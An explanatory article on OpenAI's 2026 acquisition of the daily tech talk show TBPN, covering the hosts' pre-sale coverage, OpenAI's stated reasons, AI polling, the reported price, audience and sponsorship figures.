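# OpenAI's purchase of the tech talk show TBPN

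## The show, its hosts and its rise before the sale

TBPN, short for Technology Business Programming Network, is a live talk show about technology and business. John Coogan and Jordi Hays, two former startup founders, host it from a Los Angeles studio for three hours every weekday. On 2 April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bought the show and the small company behind it. OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase by publishing a staff message from Fidji Simo, then its CEO of Applications, who ran its products. Simo promised that the hosts would keep choosing their own guests and subjects, and she put the team under Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that TBPN was his favorite tech show, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. OpenAI had never bought a media company before; it had made its earlier acquisitions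 mostly to bring in AI talent, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026).

Much of the argument since the sale has been about whether Coogan and Hays can speak freely about OpenAI now that it employs them. The obvious comparison is with their coverage in the eighteen months or so before the sale. They were friendly then to nearly everyone in the industry, including OpenAI, though Hays in particular could also be quite harsh about the company.

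### From weekly podcast to daily broadcast

Coogan and Hays started a weekly podcast called Technology Brothers in October 2024. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), an NPR report, and TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media* both give that month. Dylan Abruscato, the show's president, gave the same month in Television Academy's *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN* (2026). Axios gives only the year, and a profile excerpted by Talking Biz News has "late 2024".

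The two hosts first recorded the show with one producer in a dark room at the Jonathan Club, a members' club in downtown Los Angeles. They wore suits as a joke about an industry that wears T-shirts, Coogan told the technology reporter Eric Newcomer in Newcomer's *John Coogan on Selling TBPN to OpenAI* (2026). For the first few months, a couple of hundred hours of recording by Coogan's count, they had no guests. They reacted to posts from X and news articles, or read a long article through and explained the background.

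The podcast went from one episode a week to three and then five, then went live, and then added guests. Abruscato says they went live because AI news was moving so fast that an episode felt stale by the time it reached podcast feeds. The three-hour livestream from Hollywood began in March 2025, when the show also took the name TBPN, which Coogan likes because it sounds like ESPN or CNBC. He has described TBPN as a show with the brand of a network, meaning that he and Hays wanted to spend their time on air rather than run a newsroom or manage other presenters.

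In September 2025 they hired Abruscato, mainly to bring in more advertising. He had started as a page at NBC, worked at CNBC, and then joined HQ Trivia, a live quiz show app. The company had only about ten people when OpenAI bought it.

### What an episode looked like

TBPN published a timed rundown and a transcript of its 11 December 2025 episode, which makes it a convenient sample. Coogan announces the date and says the show is live from the "UltraDome, the temple of technology, the fortress of finance, the capital of capital". An advertisement for Ramp, a corporate-card company, follows almost at once. He and Hays then spend half an hour on the news that SpaceX plans to go public. Hays reads from an Ars Technica article about it, with interruptions. Coogan goes through Elon Musk's missed predictions, including tourist trips around the moon by 2018, and jokes that he compiled them like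 the writer of a hit piece. He still sides with Musk, because he thinks Musk is at least telling an optimistic story about the future. A remark about data centers in space turns mid-thought into an advertisement for the AI coding company Cognition.

The hosts then discuss Oracle's results and OpenAI's partnership with Disney, before talking with the media reporter Dylan Byers for half an hour and with Simo, who would announce the purchase of the show less than four months later, for about twenty-five minutes. In the last hour, four guests get ten or fifteen minutes each. One is a neurosurgeon who wants more self-driving cars on the road, and the other three are founders who have just raised money. The backers of one founder, Angela Jiang of Worktrace AI, included OpenAI's own investment fund. Abruscato describes the usual day similarly, with the hosts alone until noon, one or two big names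 before one o'clock, and then a "lightning round" of funding announcements and young companies.

TBPN borrows its style from sports television. The New York Times called it "SportsCenter for the terminally online M.B.A. grad", after ESPN's daily sports news program. When a company raises money, the hosts bang a giant gong. In the summer of 2025, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, were competing for AI researchers with offers of around $100 million. TBPN covered each move the way a sports channel covers a player changing teams, with breaking-news alerts and trading cards for social media. Abruscato counts this among the main reasons people heard of the show. Coogan says that neither host watches much sport and that they wanted the energy more than the technique. They also keep two helmets in the studio, one for the "steel man" and one for the "straw man", so that when they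 agree, one of them can put on a helmet and argue the other side.

Many people knew the show only through clips, which the staff cut from each interview for X, LinkedIn and other platforms. Guests also shared clips of their own interviews. The Ankler noted that the show had only 56,000 YouTube subscribers but had been the subject of long profiles in the New York Times, Vanity Fair and The New Yorker. It attributed this attention to the billionaires, investors and founders who obsessively shared and picked apart the show's clips.

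### The hosts and Sam Altman

Coogan co-founded Soylent, which sells meal-replacement drinks, and Altman invested in it. In a post on the day of the sale, reproduced in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Buys TBPN* (2026), Coogan dated the investment to 2013 and credited Altman with later helping the company through a serious problem. The two knew each other through Y Combinator, the startup incubator that Altman once led. Coogan later became an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, and stayed there for about the first six months of the podcast. The first deal he came across at the firm was OpenAI's funding round after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. He also ran a YouTube channel of documentary-style videos about technology companies and the people who run them, and built it up to nearly half a million subscribers.

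Hays came from advertising. He started a YouTube ad network in college and later co-founded Party Round, a platform that startups used to raise money. A mutual friend introduced him to Coogan. The interviewer jdahl, who spent time with them in November 2025, said that Coogan obsesses over production while Hays runs the commercial side, and that both like technology and business, but Coogan prefers technology and Hays prefers business.

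Altman had backed Coogan thirteen years before OpenAI bought TBPN, and Coogan has spoken warmly of him ever since. Coogan told Newcomer that they had had a good working relationship throughout his career, and that working with Altman in 2026 was "sort of a contrarian move". If Coogan goes easy on Altman now, the reason could be either the sale or the earlier investment, which makes it harder to judge the sale's effects from his behavior. Hays seems to have had no such history with Altman. His statement for OpenAI's announcement mentioned "getting to know Sam and the OpenAI team" over the previous year, which suggests they met fairly recently. His behavior is therefore better evidence of the sale's effects than Coogan's.

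### How the show got its guests

By the spring of 2026 TBPN, a company of ten people, had interviewed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Alex Karp of Palantir, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Mark Cuban. It had also interviewed Altman several times.

Many of the guests already knew the hosts, according to the profile that Talking Biz News excerpted. The audience also helped attract guests, since it included founders, investors and executives, the people technology executives most want to reach. Timing also mattered. The tech industry was at odds with the traditional press, and its leading figures had gladly accepted "a warm embrace" from two insiders, according to The Information's 2025 profile of the pair.

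The hosts do not consider themselves journalists and were not competing for scoops. Abruscato says that public relations firms and founders offer him exclusive news dozens of times a day, and that he sends all of it to the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg or the Financial Times, whose reporters will ask the hard questions. He then invites the same people onto TBPN to discuss the news. This is an easy invitation for a chief executive to accept. He says guests at the level of Zuckerberg and Nadella still took a good deal of negotiation, but others came on after a text message and a video link. When the hosts broadcast from Meta's annual event, Coogan read out a Ramp advertisement before Zuckerberg came on, and Zuckerberg rang the gong.

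Altman's appearance on 5 February 2026 best shows what the arrangement gave a guest. OpenAI had said in January that it would put ads in ChatGPT. The day before the show, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and launched a Super Bowl campaign mocking ads in chatbot answers. According to a long account in PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, Altman called the commercials funny but objected that Anthropic was using a deceptive ad to criticize deceptive ads. The hosts asked whether he wished OpenAI had started on advertising sooner, what was holding back AI development (chips, he said), whether software was dead, and when data centers in space would be useful to him. The Information had reported in December that OpenAI was considering whether its models should favor sponsored content in their answers. PPC Land's account, which is not a full transcript, includes no question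 about this.

The hosts' title for the interview, *Sam Altman Breaks Down Codex 5.3, Responds to Anthropic's Attack Ads* (2026), also favored OpenAI, which would have described the ads in roughly the same terms. Fortune (2026) reported that TBPN put up a parody website named Claude With Ads during the same dispute. Two months before the sale, Coogan and Hays were already taking OpenAI's side against its main competitor, at least in jest, without needing an owner's instruction.

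### Friendliness and criticism before the sale

People who wrote about the show mostly agreed that it was friendly to the tech industry, but disagreed on whether that was a problem. The New York Times called it "Silicon Valley's newest obsession", a phrase that both TBPN and OpenAI have quoted. A profile in Talking Biz News mentioned that the hosts congratulated prominent couples in the industry on their engagements. Elizabeth Spiers, a media strategist who co-founded the website Gawker, told NPR that the hosts generally believe most of what happens in Silicon Valley is good for society, and that their coverage reflects this. *The Show For Big Tech Sellouts Sold Out To Big Tech*, published in the newsletter Garbage Day, criticized the hosts most harshly, arguing that they had unfettered access to the most powerful men in technology but asked them almost nothing important or interesting.

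Coogan does not really dispute the description. He calls the approach "golden retriever mode" and says that he and Hays, having started companies, know how hard it is and want to put out something positive. If a young founder gives a weak pitch, they might call for a round of applause for corporate jargon and criticize no further. He also says that investors and publicists rarely try to influence coverage, and thinks the months without guests protected him because he had no bookings to lose. That was probably true in 2024. It is less convincing for late 2025, when interviews filled about half the running time and the show listed 22 sponsors, nearly all of them technology companies and one of them Google's Gemini, a direct rival of ChatGPT. TBPN was always tied to the industry it covered, though not to any single company in it.

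The hosts teased some of the companies they covered and occasionally passed judgment on them. When the payroll company Rippling accused its competitor Deel of planting a spy, they made fun of both sides and wore tuxedos on air for about a week, as Coogan remembers it. They had Roy Lee, the founder of the deliberately provocative startup Cluely, on the show three times, and concluded that a company can introduce itself by provoking people but cannot make that its whole business.

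The clearest criticism of OpenAI is in TBPN's published transcript of an episode from early November 2025. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had said at a Wall Street Journal event that the government might provide a "backstop" for investment in AI chips, a guarantee that lenders would be repaid. This would make the loans cheaper and let companies borrow more against the same chips. Friar then wrote on LinkedIn that she had not been asking for a backstop for OpenAI.

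Hays said she could take the remark back, but in the moment she had agreed with the interviewer. He objected that a lender who cannot lose money will lend as much as possible and leave the public with the losses. He compared the idea to banks in 2005 announcing very risky lending and asking in advance for a promise of rescue. He doubted that voters who could not afford a home would support a federal guarantee "so you can get more videos of your cat dressed up like a doctor". He added that people had trouble taking the race to superintelligence seriously when companies like OpenAI were making short-video apps.

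Altman posted a denial while the show was on air, and Hays went through that too. OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and Altman cited consumer devices and robots as part of how it would pay. Hays thought these would probably lose money too and said they gave him no more confidence. He also read out, and said he agreed with, a post by the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called Friar's idea a worse form of regulatory capture (an industry bending the rules to its own benefit) than anything he had seen in proposed US legislation.

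Coogan was much milder. He said he was fine with a backstop, that the government had acted as one in 2008, and that letting the banks fail would only have made the recession longer. He objected to Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, saying it out loud, "telling everyone how the magic trick works", and called her remark a crazy piece of communications. When he suggested that everyone, including Friar, agreed there would be no bailout, Hays interrupted to distinguish a bailout of OpenAI from a guarantee of its lenders' loans, and said he still expected the guarantee.

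This is a single episode, and Hays himself claimed only that, overall, the hosts had been "critical of the industry at times". But it concerned the weakest point in OpenAI's case, whether the company could pay for what it had promised to buy, and Hays kept pressing the question after both Friar and Altman had issued corrections.

In all of this, only the hosts and their staff were talking. Interviews with OpenAI's people were friendlier. Coogan has explained that he and Hays love advertising, cover their own show in sponsors' logos, and were "over the moon" that ChatGPT would carry ads. So when someone from OpenAI came on, they asked how big the ad business could get rather than whether ads in a chatbot were a bad idea. He told Newcomer that they already agreed with the strategy, which made their relationship with OpenAI friendlier than most interviewers' at the time. A soft interview with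 Altman after April 2026 would therefore not be a change. It would be more significant if Hays stopped talking about OpenAI's finances the way he did that November.

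## What OpenAI said about why it bought TBPN

### Simo's message

OpenAI gave its official reasons in Simo's message to staff, which is a few hundred words long. OpenAI published the message the same day, so she presumably wrote it for outsiders too. The Information reported that some employees thought the news was a late April Fools' joke.

Simo opened by praising the team, including its "proven ability to convene influential voices across tech, business, and culture". She then turned to a problem with OpenAI's own communications. She had concluded that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us", because OpenAI is not a typical company and is driving a very big technological shift. She did not say what was wrong with the usual methods or where they had failed.

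OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, benefits everyone. Simo wrote that OpenAI therefore has a responsibility to make room for "a real, constructive conversation" about what AI is changing, with "builders and people using the technology at the center". Builders and users are a much narrower group than everyone. When NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters a month before the sale, 44% had not used ChatGPT or a similar product in the previous two or three months. Someone who loses work to AI, or lives beside a new data center, has plenty at stake in those changes without being a builder or a user.

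Simo then argued that because TBPN had already made such a space, it made more sense to bring the team in and help it grow than to try to recreate it. This is a fair argument against starting a copy of TBPN inside OpenAI, but it does not explain why OpenAI had to own the show. TBPN was profitable, aired every weekday and regularly had OpenAI's executives on as guests. OpenAI could have helped it grow by sponsoring it, as Google's Gemini already did.

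Her one claim about the show itself was that independence makes it credible. She said TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, which she called "foundational to their credibility", and that the purchase agreement would protect this. On her account, OpenAI wants the show to be independent because an independent show is worth more. This business reason may be more dependable than pure principle, as long as OpenAI keeps thinking that credibility is what it needs from TBPN.

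The last reason was again about the company. The team had helped many brands market themselves online, and she was impressed by its marketing ideas. She could not wait to "leverage their talent outside of the show" and find new ways to bring AI to the world while helping people understand its effect on their daily lives. She was treating marketing and public education as the same job. This is also the only reason she gave that clearly requires OpenAI to employ the team, since a sponsor could not have put Coogan and Hays to work on its own campaigns.

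### What Hays, Altman and Lehane added

Below Simo's message, OpenAI published a statement from Jordi Hays. He said that Altman's team had impressed him with its openness to feedback, and that "moving from commentary to real impact" on how people around the world get and understand AI was "incredibly important to us". Taken literally, his statement describes a change of job, since people who comment on an industry do not usually help distribute its products.

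Coogan told viewers that day that little would change. He said TBPN was "not going away" and would stay live for three hours a day, and that he and Hays did not "need to run anything through anyone", Axios reported. This is compatible with Hays's statement if Hays meant the marketing work and Coogan meant the show. Still, Hays, who had criticized OpenAI's finances in November, was now treating commentary as something to move on from.

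Abruscato, the show's president, gave a more practical reason in his June interview with Television Academy. He wanted TBPN to have its own version of DealBook, the New York Times' business news operation, to cover Davos and the Milken Institute's conference properly, and to tour colleges. Ten people with no outside investment could not do all that. This is more a reason for TBPN to sell than for OpenAI to buy, but it fits Chris Lehane's comment to Semafor that "a big focus" of the deal was giving the hosts the resources to reach more people (*OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem*, 2026).

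Altman wrote on X that he wanted the hosts to keep doing what they did well. "I don't expect them to go any easier on us," he added, and joked that he would help by making "occasional stupid decisions". The post was gracious but easy to write, and he would probably have written it whatever he wanted from the show.

Altman was more revealing in an interview with Axios co-founder Mike Allen the same day. He praised the hosts for covering AI with technical depth and without sensationalism, and said the show resonated with developers and builders, whom he wanted to be "fully informed". He also called the hosts "genius marketers" and said that "there's got to be better marketing for AI", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Calls TBPN Hosts ‘Genius Marketers,’ Vows Editorial Independence*. He said his only worry was "making sure that the world still trusts that they're going to be harsh", which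 is slightly different from worrying about whether the show will be independent.

Lehane talked most openly about what OpenAI would get. In *OpenAI isn’t just buying a podcast*, Gold and Stelter reported that he told CNN the deal was about messaging. He said the hosts had "really cracked the code" with a small but very important audience of developers, entrepreneurs and "thought leaders in AI", and OpenAI wanted to help them explain the ideas behind AI to "bigger and bigger audiences". He said their skills would also be useful as OpenAI built "some of our own franchises and our own channels". This amounts to a plan for owned media, meaning shows or publications that a company uses to reach people directly instead of through advertising or press coverage. Simo had not mentioned any other channels.

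Lehane compared the deal to sponsored content in news outlets and to the channels that sports teams run. Neither is very independent, since advertisers pay for sponsored content and viewers don't expect a team's own channel to criticize the team harshly. Yet he also told Semafor that the more independent the show was, and the more people recognized this, "the more effective it's going to be". He agreed with Simo that independence was useful to OpenAI. If he is right, OpenAI has an incentive to leave Coogan and Hays alone, but that incentive is weaker when a critical segment would hurt the company more than a small loss of credibility would.

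### The order to drop "side quests"

About two weeks before the purchase, the Wall Street Journal reported that Simo had told a staff meeting, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." She wanted more productivity, particularly "on the business front", after a year in which OpenAI had launched the video generator Sora, the web browser Atlas and several other products, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. OpenAI had already scaled back Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT shopping feature that Simo had doubted. Before buying TBPN, it went on to shut down Sora and indefinitely postpone its plan to let ChatGPT write erotica.

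Gold and Stelter asked Lehane whether TBPN was another side quest. He answered that OpenAI was focused on where it allocated its compute, the computing power that AI runs on, and that "TBPN has nothing to do with compute." This separates TBPN from Sora, which had used a great deal of scarce compute. But the remarks the Journal quoted were about distraction, and a talk show can take up executives' time and money without using compute. Compute is also not an obvious reason to scale back a checkout button.

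Simo's job suggests a better explanation for why OpenAI bought TBPN after she had told her staff to drop worthy extra projects. She had been overseeing OpenAI's communications department, which had lacked a chief since Hannah Wong left earlier in the year, according to *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions* (Shontell, 2026). The Information reported that Simo led the deal after a series of public relations stumbles. In those circumstances, hiring people who were good at communications could count as core business. The purchase mostly fits her instruction if OpenAI made it to improve its own communications, but still contradicts it if the aim was to serve public debate.

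### OpenAI's reputation in the spring of 2026

The most public stumble involved military contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for firm bans on using its AI for mass surveillance of American citizens and in weapons that can decide to strike a target without human oversight. The two sides did not agree, and the Trump administration said it was labeling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Within hours, OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon covering classified military networks, though Altman had said earlier that week that he supported Anthropic's position.

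Some critics started a campaign to persuade ChatGPT users to switch to Anthropic's Claude, according to Fortune (2026). Altman conceded that the sequence of events did not "look great". By 3 March he was renegotiating the Pentagon deal, which he called "opportunistic and sloppy", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). A month later, on the day OpenAI bought TBPN, the journalist Laurie Segall released an interview in which Altman discussed both the deal and the end of Sora (iHeartMedia, 2026). Around this time, he also said he had misjudged how much people distrusted AI, according to the NPR report carried by Michigan Public.

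An NBC News poll showed this distrust, with 57% of voters saying the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% saying the opposite. Only 26% had positive feelings about AI, while 46% had negative ones. Of the fourteen people, groups and other subjects in the poll, only the Democratic Party and Iran had a worse balance of positive and negative feelings. The interviews took place from 27 February to 3 March, during the quarrel over the Pentagon, which may have made the answers a little harsher.

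Three days before the purchase, Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults that also found growing pessimism about AI. In the survey, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs had risen from 56% to 70%.

The March Quinnipiac survey is relevant to Altman's idea that AI mainly needs better marketing, because it asked people how much they knew about AI. Half of those who said they knew "a great deal" were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The more knowledgeable group was also much more likely to be excited about AI, by 44% to 12%. This is weak evidence because people judged their own knowledge, but it hardly suggests that a better explanation of AI would stop the public from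 worrying.

Public opinion of AI had not recovered by the autumn. When Quinnipiac asked again in September, 53% still expected more harm than good, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to its second release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That distrust is a handicap for any show an AI company owns. In October, 57% told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that AI was bad for society, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). An AP-NORC poll that month found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

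How negative the results are depends on the question and the pollster. Semafor reported that Bentley University and Gallup found nearly 40% of adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier but a much smaller share than in Quinnipiac's surveys. These polls came after OpenAI made its decision in April, so they cannot explain it. They do show that the problem Altman described persisted, although nobody would expect one talk show to have changed the results.

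OpenAI also needed to appeal to investors. In the week of the purchase, it announced a $122 billion funding round at an $852 billion valuation, and The Information expected it to go public late in the year. Five days after the deal, Kahn (2026) asked in *OpenAI is a drama company. Will that hurt its IPO chances?* whether the company's troubles would put off buyers of its shares. Investors are part of TBPN's audience, so a friendly show would be useful to a company preparing to sell them stock. However, Simo did not mention the listing, and only the timing connects it to the purchase.

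Gold and Stelter wrote that OpenAI approached TBPN "earlier this year", which could mean January or March. If it was January, the idea came before the Pentagon quarrel and both of the spring polls, and Simo may already have been negotiating when she warned the staff about side quests. Any of these events could have made OpenAI more eager for the deal, but none can be shown to have started it.

### Four readings of the motive

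People have suggested that OpenAI bought TBPN to serve public debate, repair its image, gain influence among technology insiders, or hire marketing talent. It could easily have had more than one of these motives.

Simo's talk of responsibility and Altman's stated wish for the hosts to stay harsh support the first. But TBPN's viewers are founders and investors, who already have plenty of opportunities to talk about AI. Simo did not promise to bring in people who fear or oppose the technology, and she did not say what would make a conversation unconstructive. The best reply is Lehane's hope that TBPN will reach much bigger audiences, but he did not say how it would do so.

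The view that OpenAI bought TBPN to repair its image draws on Simo's remark about the communications playbook, Altman's call for better marketing, and the polls. Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, argued that a show with a positive view of AI could help change the story in the United States, where people are much less optimistic about the technology than in China. Sara M. Watson, a technology critic, told NPR that the industry had a "narrative change problem" because the public had become skeptical of its claims. But a voter worried about losing a job is unlikely to watch Coogan and Hays for three hours on a weekday. The purchase makes sense as a way to repair OpenAI's image with the general public mainly because of the clips and the marketing work outside the show.

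Influence among industry insiders fits TBPN's existing audience much better. Altman and Lehane both said they wanted to reach developers and builders, and Simo praised the team for bringing influential people together. These people decide which company's models to build on, where to work and what to invest in, and OpenAI competes with Anthropic for all three. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, told NPR that OpenAI seemed to be "trying to control the conversation within the industry". Watson added that AI companies had reason to encourage optimism among their own staff, some of whom were leaving, including a safety researcher who had quit Anthropic to study poetry.

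The writer and investor Om Malik (2026) came to a similar view from where OpenAI placed TBPN in its organization. He compared the show to a room where people in technology talk openly because they feel they are among peers. He thought the best part of the announcement was that OpenAI had put the show under strategy, with Lehane, its chief political operative, in charge, rather than under communications. A company that only wanted publicity would more naturally have chosen communications, but OpenAI had no communications chief in place, so the placement may also have been a matter of convenience.

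The evidence for the hiring motive is the most concrete, because Simo said outright that she would use the team for other work. Shontell suggested that the deal might be an "acqui-hire", a purchase made to get a company's staff, and most of OpenAI's earlier acquisitions had been acqui-hires. OpenAI's need for staff soon grew. On 3 April Simo went on medical leave and Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, stepped down to recover from cancer, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Gary Briggs, formerly of Meta, temporarily took over marketing. Rouch's departure cannot have been a reason for the purchase, though, unless OpenAI already knew that she was leaving.

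Wanting to hire Coogan and Hays does not by itself explain why OpenAI kept the show going. They meet at six in the morning, prepare until eleven and are on the air until two, which leaves only the afternoon for marketing work outside the show. A company that wanted only their advice would have taken them off the air or paid them as consultants.

The combination of hiring TBPN's team and gaining influence among insiders best explains the deal. OpenAI's executives named the audience they wanted and the extra work they had in mind for the team, and TBPN could already provide both in April 2026. Their argument that the deal would serve public debate was vaguer and depended on an audience the show did not yet have.

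### How far to trust OpenAI's own account

Companies usually describe their purchases in flattering terms, so the less flattering remarks deserve more weight. Altman and Lehane had just promised that the show would be independent, and they talked about marketing and messaging even though it made that promise harder to believe. This is a good reason to think they meant those remarks. It is not conclusive, because investors and business reporters may have found a marketing purchase more sensible than a charitable one, and both men would have known that.

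The talk of responsibility is harder to assess, because Simo would have had reason to write it whether or not she believed it. Her message isn't enough to determine how much each motive counted, or whether OpenAI would have bought a less friendly show with the same audience. Emails and board papers from before the deal would be much better evidence on both points. The message does include a public commitment that TBPN will choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, which viewers can compare with what happens on the air.

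OpenAI's reasons for buying TBPN in April may not determine what it does with the show later. Simo, who had championed the purchase and written the case for it, was on leave a day after announcing it. Fortune (2026) reported that she said in July she would not return to her post. That left other executives to decide what TBPN was for.

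## The price, the audience and the end of advertising

### The reported price

Neither OpenAI nor TBPN disclosed the terms of the sale, Bloomberg reported. The only sourced figure came from the Financial Times, which cited a person with knowledge of the terms. The opening lines of its article, reposted on Elektrine, put the price of the 11-person company in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Most later mentions of the price go back to this anonymous person. Taylor, in *How TBPN Built a $30M Media Business Without Raising a Dollar*, mentioned speculation of $100 million to $200 million but did not say who was speculating.

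OpenAI has not published its accounts, which might have revealed the price. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 8 June, so its financial details went to regulators and not to the public (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Even a public filing might not help much, since OpenAI could include so small a purchase in a total for all its acquisitions.

"Low hundreds of millions" also leaves open how much OpenAI paid in cash and how much in its own shares, and whether Coogan and Hays have to stay to collect all of it. These terms could greatly affect how much they end up with. According to Axios, OpenAI's spring valuation of $852 billion included the money raised in that funding round. By November, it was reportedly raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Any shares the hosts received in April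 could have risen in value by nearly half by then, before allowing for new shares issued in between.

### Revenue and staff

Nearly all the figures for TBPN's business originally came from TBPN. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the show expected $5 million of advertising revenue that year, "according to the company" (quoted in Roush, 2025, *Daily tech video podcast TBPN hires president*). In April 2026 The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley’s favourite tech talk show* (2026), citing the Journal, said the show had actually earned about $5 million. The forecast may have been accurate, or the later figure may be the same forecast reported as a result.

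News reports give two figures for TBPN's 2026 revenue. The lower one, $15 million, was the target when the hosts hired Abruscato in September to help triple their advertising revenue, and Axios was still using it on the day of the sale. By then the Journal had a newer figure of more than $30 million, which TBPN itself also expected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*.

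TBPN's advertising deals make the higher figure fairly believable. Hays told an Axios event in December 2025 that every deal ran for a year and that he pitched the show to sponsors as a kind of Formula One team, according to Net Influencer's *Creator-Led Tech Show ‘TBPN’ Nearly Sells Out 2026 Ad Inventory*. Each sponsor appeared in every episode and clip, and once a sponsor had signed, no competitor in its category could buy space. TBPN had nearly sold out its 2026 advertising by then, and Taylor says that Abruscato had sold the rest by January. So much of the $30 million was probably under contract by April.

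It would still have been a steep rise. TBPN listed 11 sponsors in May 2025, 22 that December and 29 in late March 2026. Thirty million dollars split among 29 sponsors is a little over $1 million each, while $5 million split among just the 11 sponsors of May 2025 is about $450,000 each. The average sponsor must therefore have agreed to pay at least twice as much as before.

TBPN said it was profitable but gave no profit figure. It had no outside investors, so the proceeds went to Coogan, Hays and anyone on the staff who held shares. The usual count of 11 staff may leave out the two hosts. The Journal had described Abruscato as the tenth person hired, not counting Coogan and Hays, which would have made 12 people in September.

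### How many people watch

The Journal put the audience at about 70,000 viewers an episode "across various online platforms", as quoted by The Decoder. Only TBPN could easily add up its viewers on X, YouTube and LinkedIn, so the number probably came from the company too. It comes without a definition of a viewer, so someone who scrolls past the livestream on X may count the same as a founder who watches for three hours.

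The show's public follower counts are modest. In the week after the sale, NPR found about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube, in a report carried by Michigan Public. The Decoder put YouTube views per episode in the low four to five digits. If the average audience of 70,000 is right, most people were watching somewhere else, presumably on X. On its best days, the show had more than 130,000 people watching at once, according to Taylor.

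Hays always wanted a small audience. "We make content for 200,000 people in the world," he has said, meaning people who run companies, invest in them or work at the most important ones. If all 70,000 viewers belonged to that group, an average episode would reach about a third of it. TBPN has not published how many do.

### What the price could have bought

The calculations below assume that "low hundreds of millions" means somewhere between $100 million and $300 million.

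| Price compared with | At $100 million | At $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 advertising revenue (about $5 million) | 20 times | 60 times |
| Projected 2026 revenue ($30 million) | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Average viewers per episode (70,000) | about $1,400 each | about $4,300 each |
| Staff (11) | about $9 million each | about $27 million each |
| OpenAI's spring valuation ($852 billion) | 0.012% | 0.035% |

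Sixty times revenue looks very high and 3.3 times looks almost cheap, but much of the difference comes from which year's revenue is used. An investor buying TBPN for its income would have looked mainly at 2026, when revenue was due to grow sixfold. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires tech industry podcast company TBPN* (2026) inferred from the $30 million that the price was fairly small by OpenAI's standards, and described the Financial Times figure as surprising. But OpenAI was planning to shut down the advertising business, so it cannot have been buying TBPN for that income. The 2026 projection is more useful for understanding the sellers. The two owners had no investors to pay back and had already sold a year of advertising, so they had little reason to accept a low offer.

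The deal looks very expensive compared with ChatGPT's ad rates, but less so compared with what TBPN's sponsors pay. According to PPC Land, OpenAI was charging $60 per thousand ad views in ChatGPT, roughly what advertisers pay for NFL broadcasts. At that rate, $1,400 would show one person about 24,000 ads. TBPN's sponsors were already due to pay about $430 per average viewer in 2026, because one viewer might decide on millions of dollars of software spending. OpenAI's purchase price equals between three and ten years of those sponsor payments.

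Sponsoring the show would have been far cheaper, since $100 million would have paid for almost a century of sponsorship at the average of about $1 million a year. But TBPN accepted only one sponsor per category, and if Gemini's contract covered AI assistants in general, OpenAI may not have been able to sponsor the show in 2026. Buying the company avoided this restriction and also gave OpenAI the power to end its rival's sponsorship. No one has reported that OpenAI had this in mind.

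The price is easier to explain as payment for people, at least by the standards of the AI industry. If OpenAI valued only the two hosts, it paid $50 million to $150 million for each, in the same range as the offers to AI researchers the summer before. But Coogan and Hays do a very different job, and the market rate for talk show hosts who also advise on marketing is hard to estimate.

These figures rule out advertising income as the motive, but they don't establish whether OpenAI wanted the audience or the people behind the show, since it got both for one price. They also give little idea of how badly OpenAI wanted the show, because a company that size can afford to overpay for something its executives merely like. Even $300 million is only a quarter of one percent of the $122 billion it had just raised.

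### Whether the advertising ended

OpenAI did not mention advertising when it announced the purchase. The Wall Street Journal reported the plan to wind down the advertising business. Axios and TheWrap both cited that report but gave no date for the wind-down.

The 29 sponsors in March included Ramp, Cisco, Shopify, the New York Stock Exchange, the payroll company Gusto and the prediction market Kalshi. Several sold AI products, among them Gemini, Cognition and the voice generator ElevenLabs.

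The advertising had shrunk considerably by September but had not ended. Coogan and Hays named no sponsors in their notes to the 1 June edition of Diet TBPN, the show's half-hour digest, but named them the next day. The missing names could reflect a pause in the advertising or just an omission. TBPN listed ten sponsors on 3 September, and Coogan and Hays were still naming sponsors on 11 September.

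All ten had been on the March list, so TBPN had lost 19 sponsors and added none, as one would expect if OpenAI was letting existing contracts run out and signing no new ones. But the deals Hays described lasted a year, and many of the 19 should still have had months to go, so some contracts probably ended early. The sponsors that left included Gemini and Cognition, whose coding product competes with OpenAI's, but also Gusto and the login company Okta, so conflicts of interest do not explain all the departures. If the remaining ten signed up for the calendar year, their names should disappear around January 2027. If they are still there that spring, OpenAI has presumably changed its mind about the wind-down.

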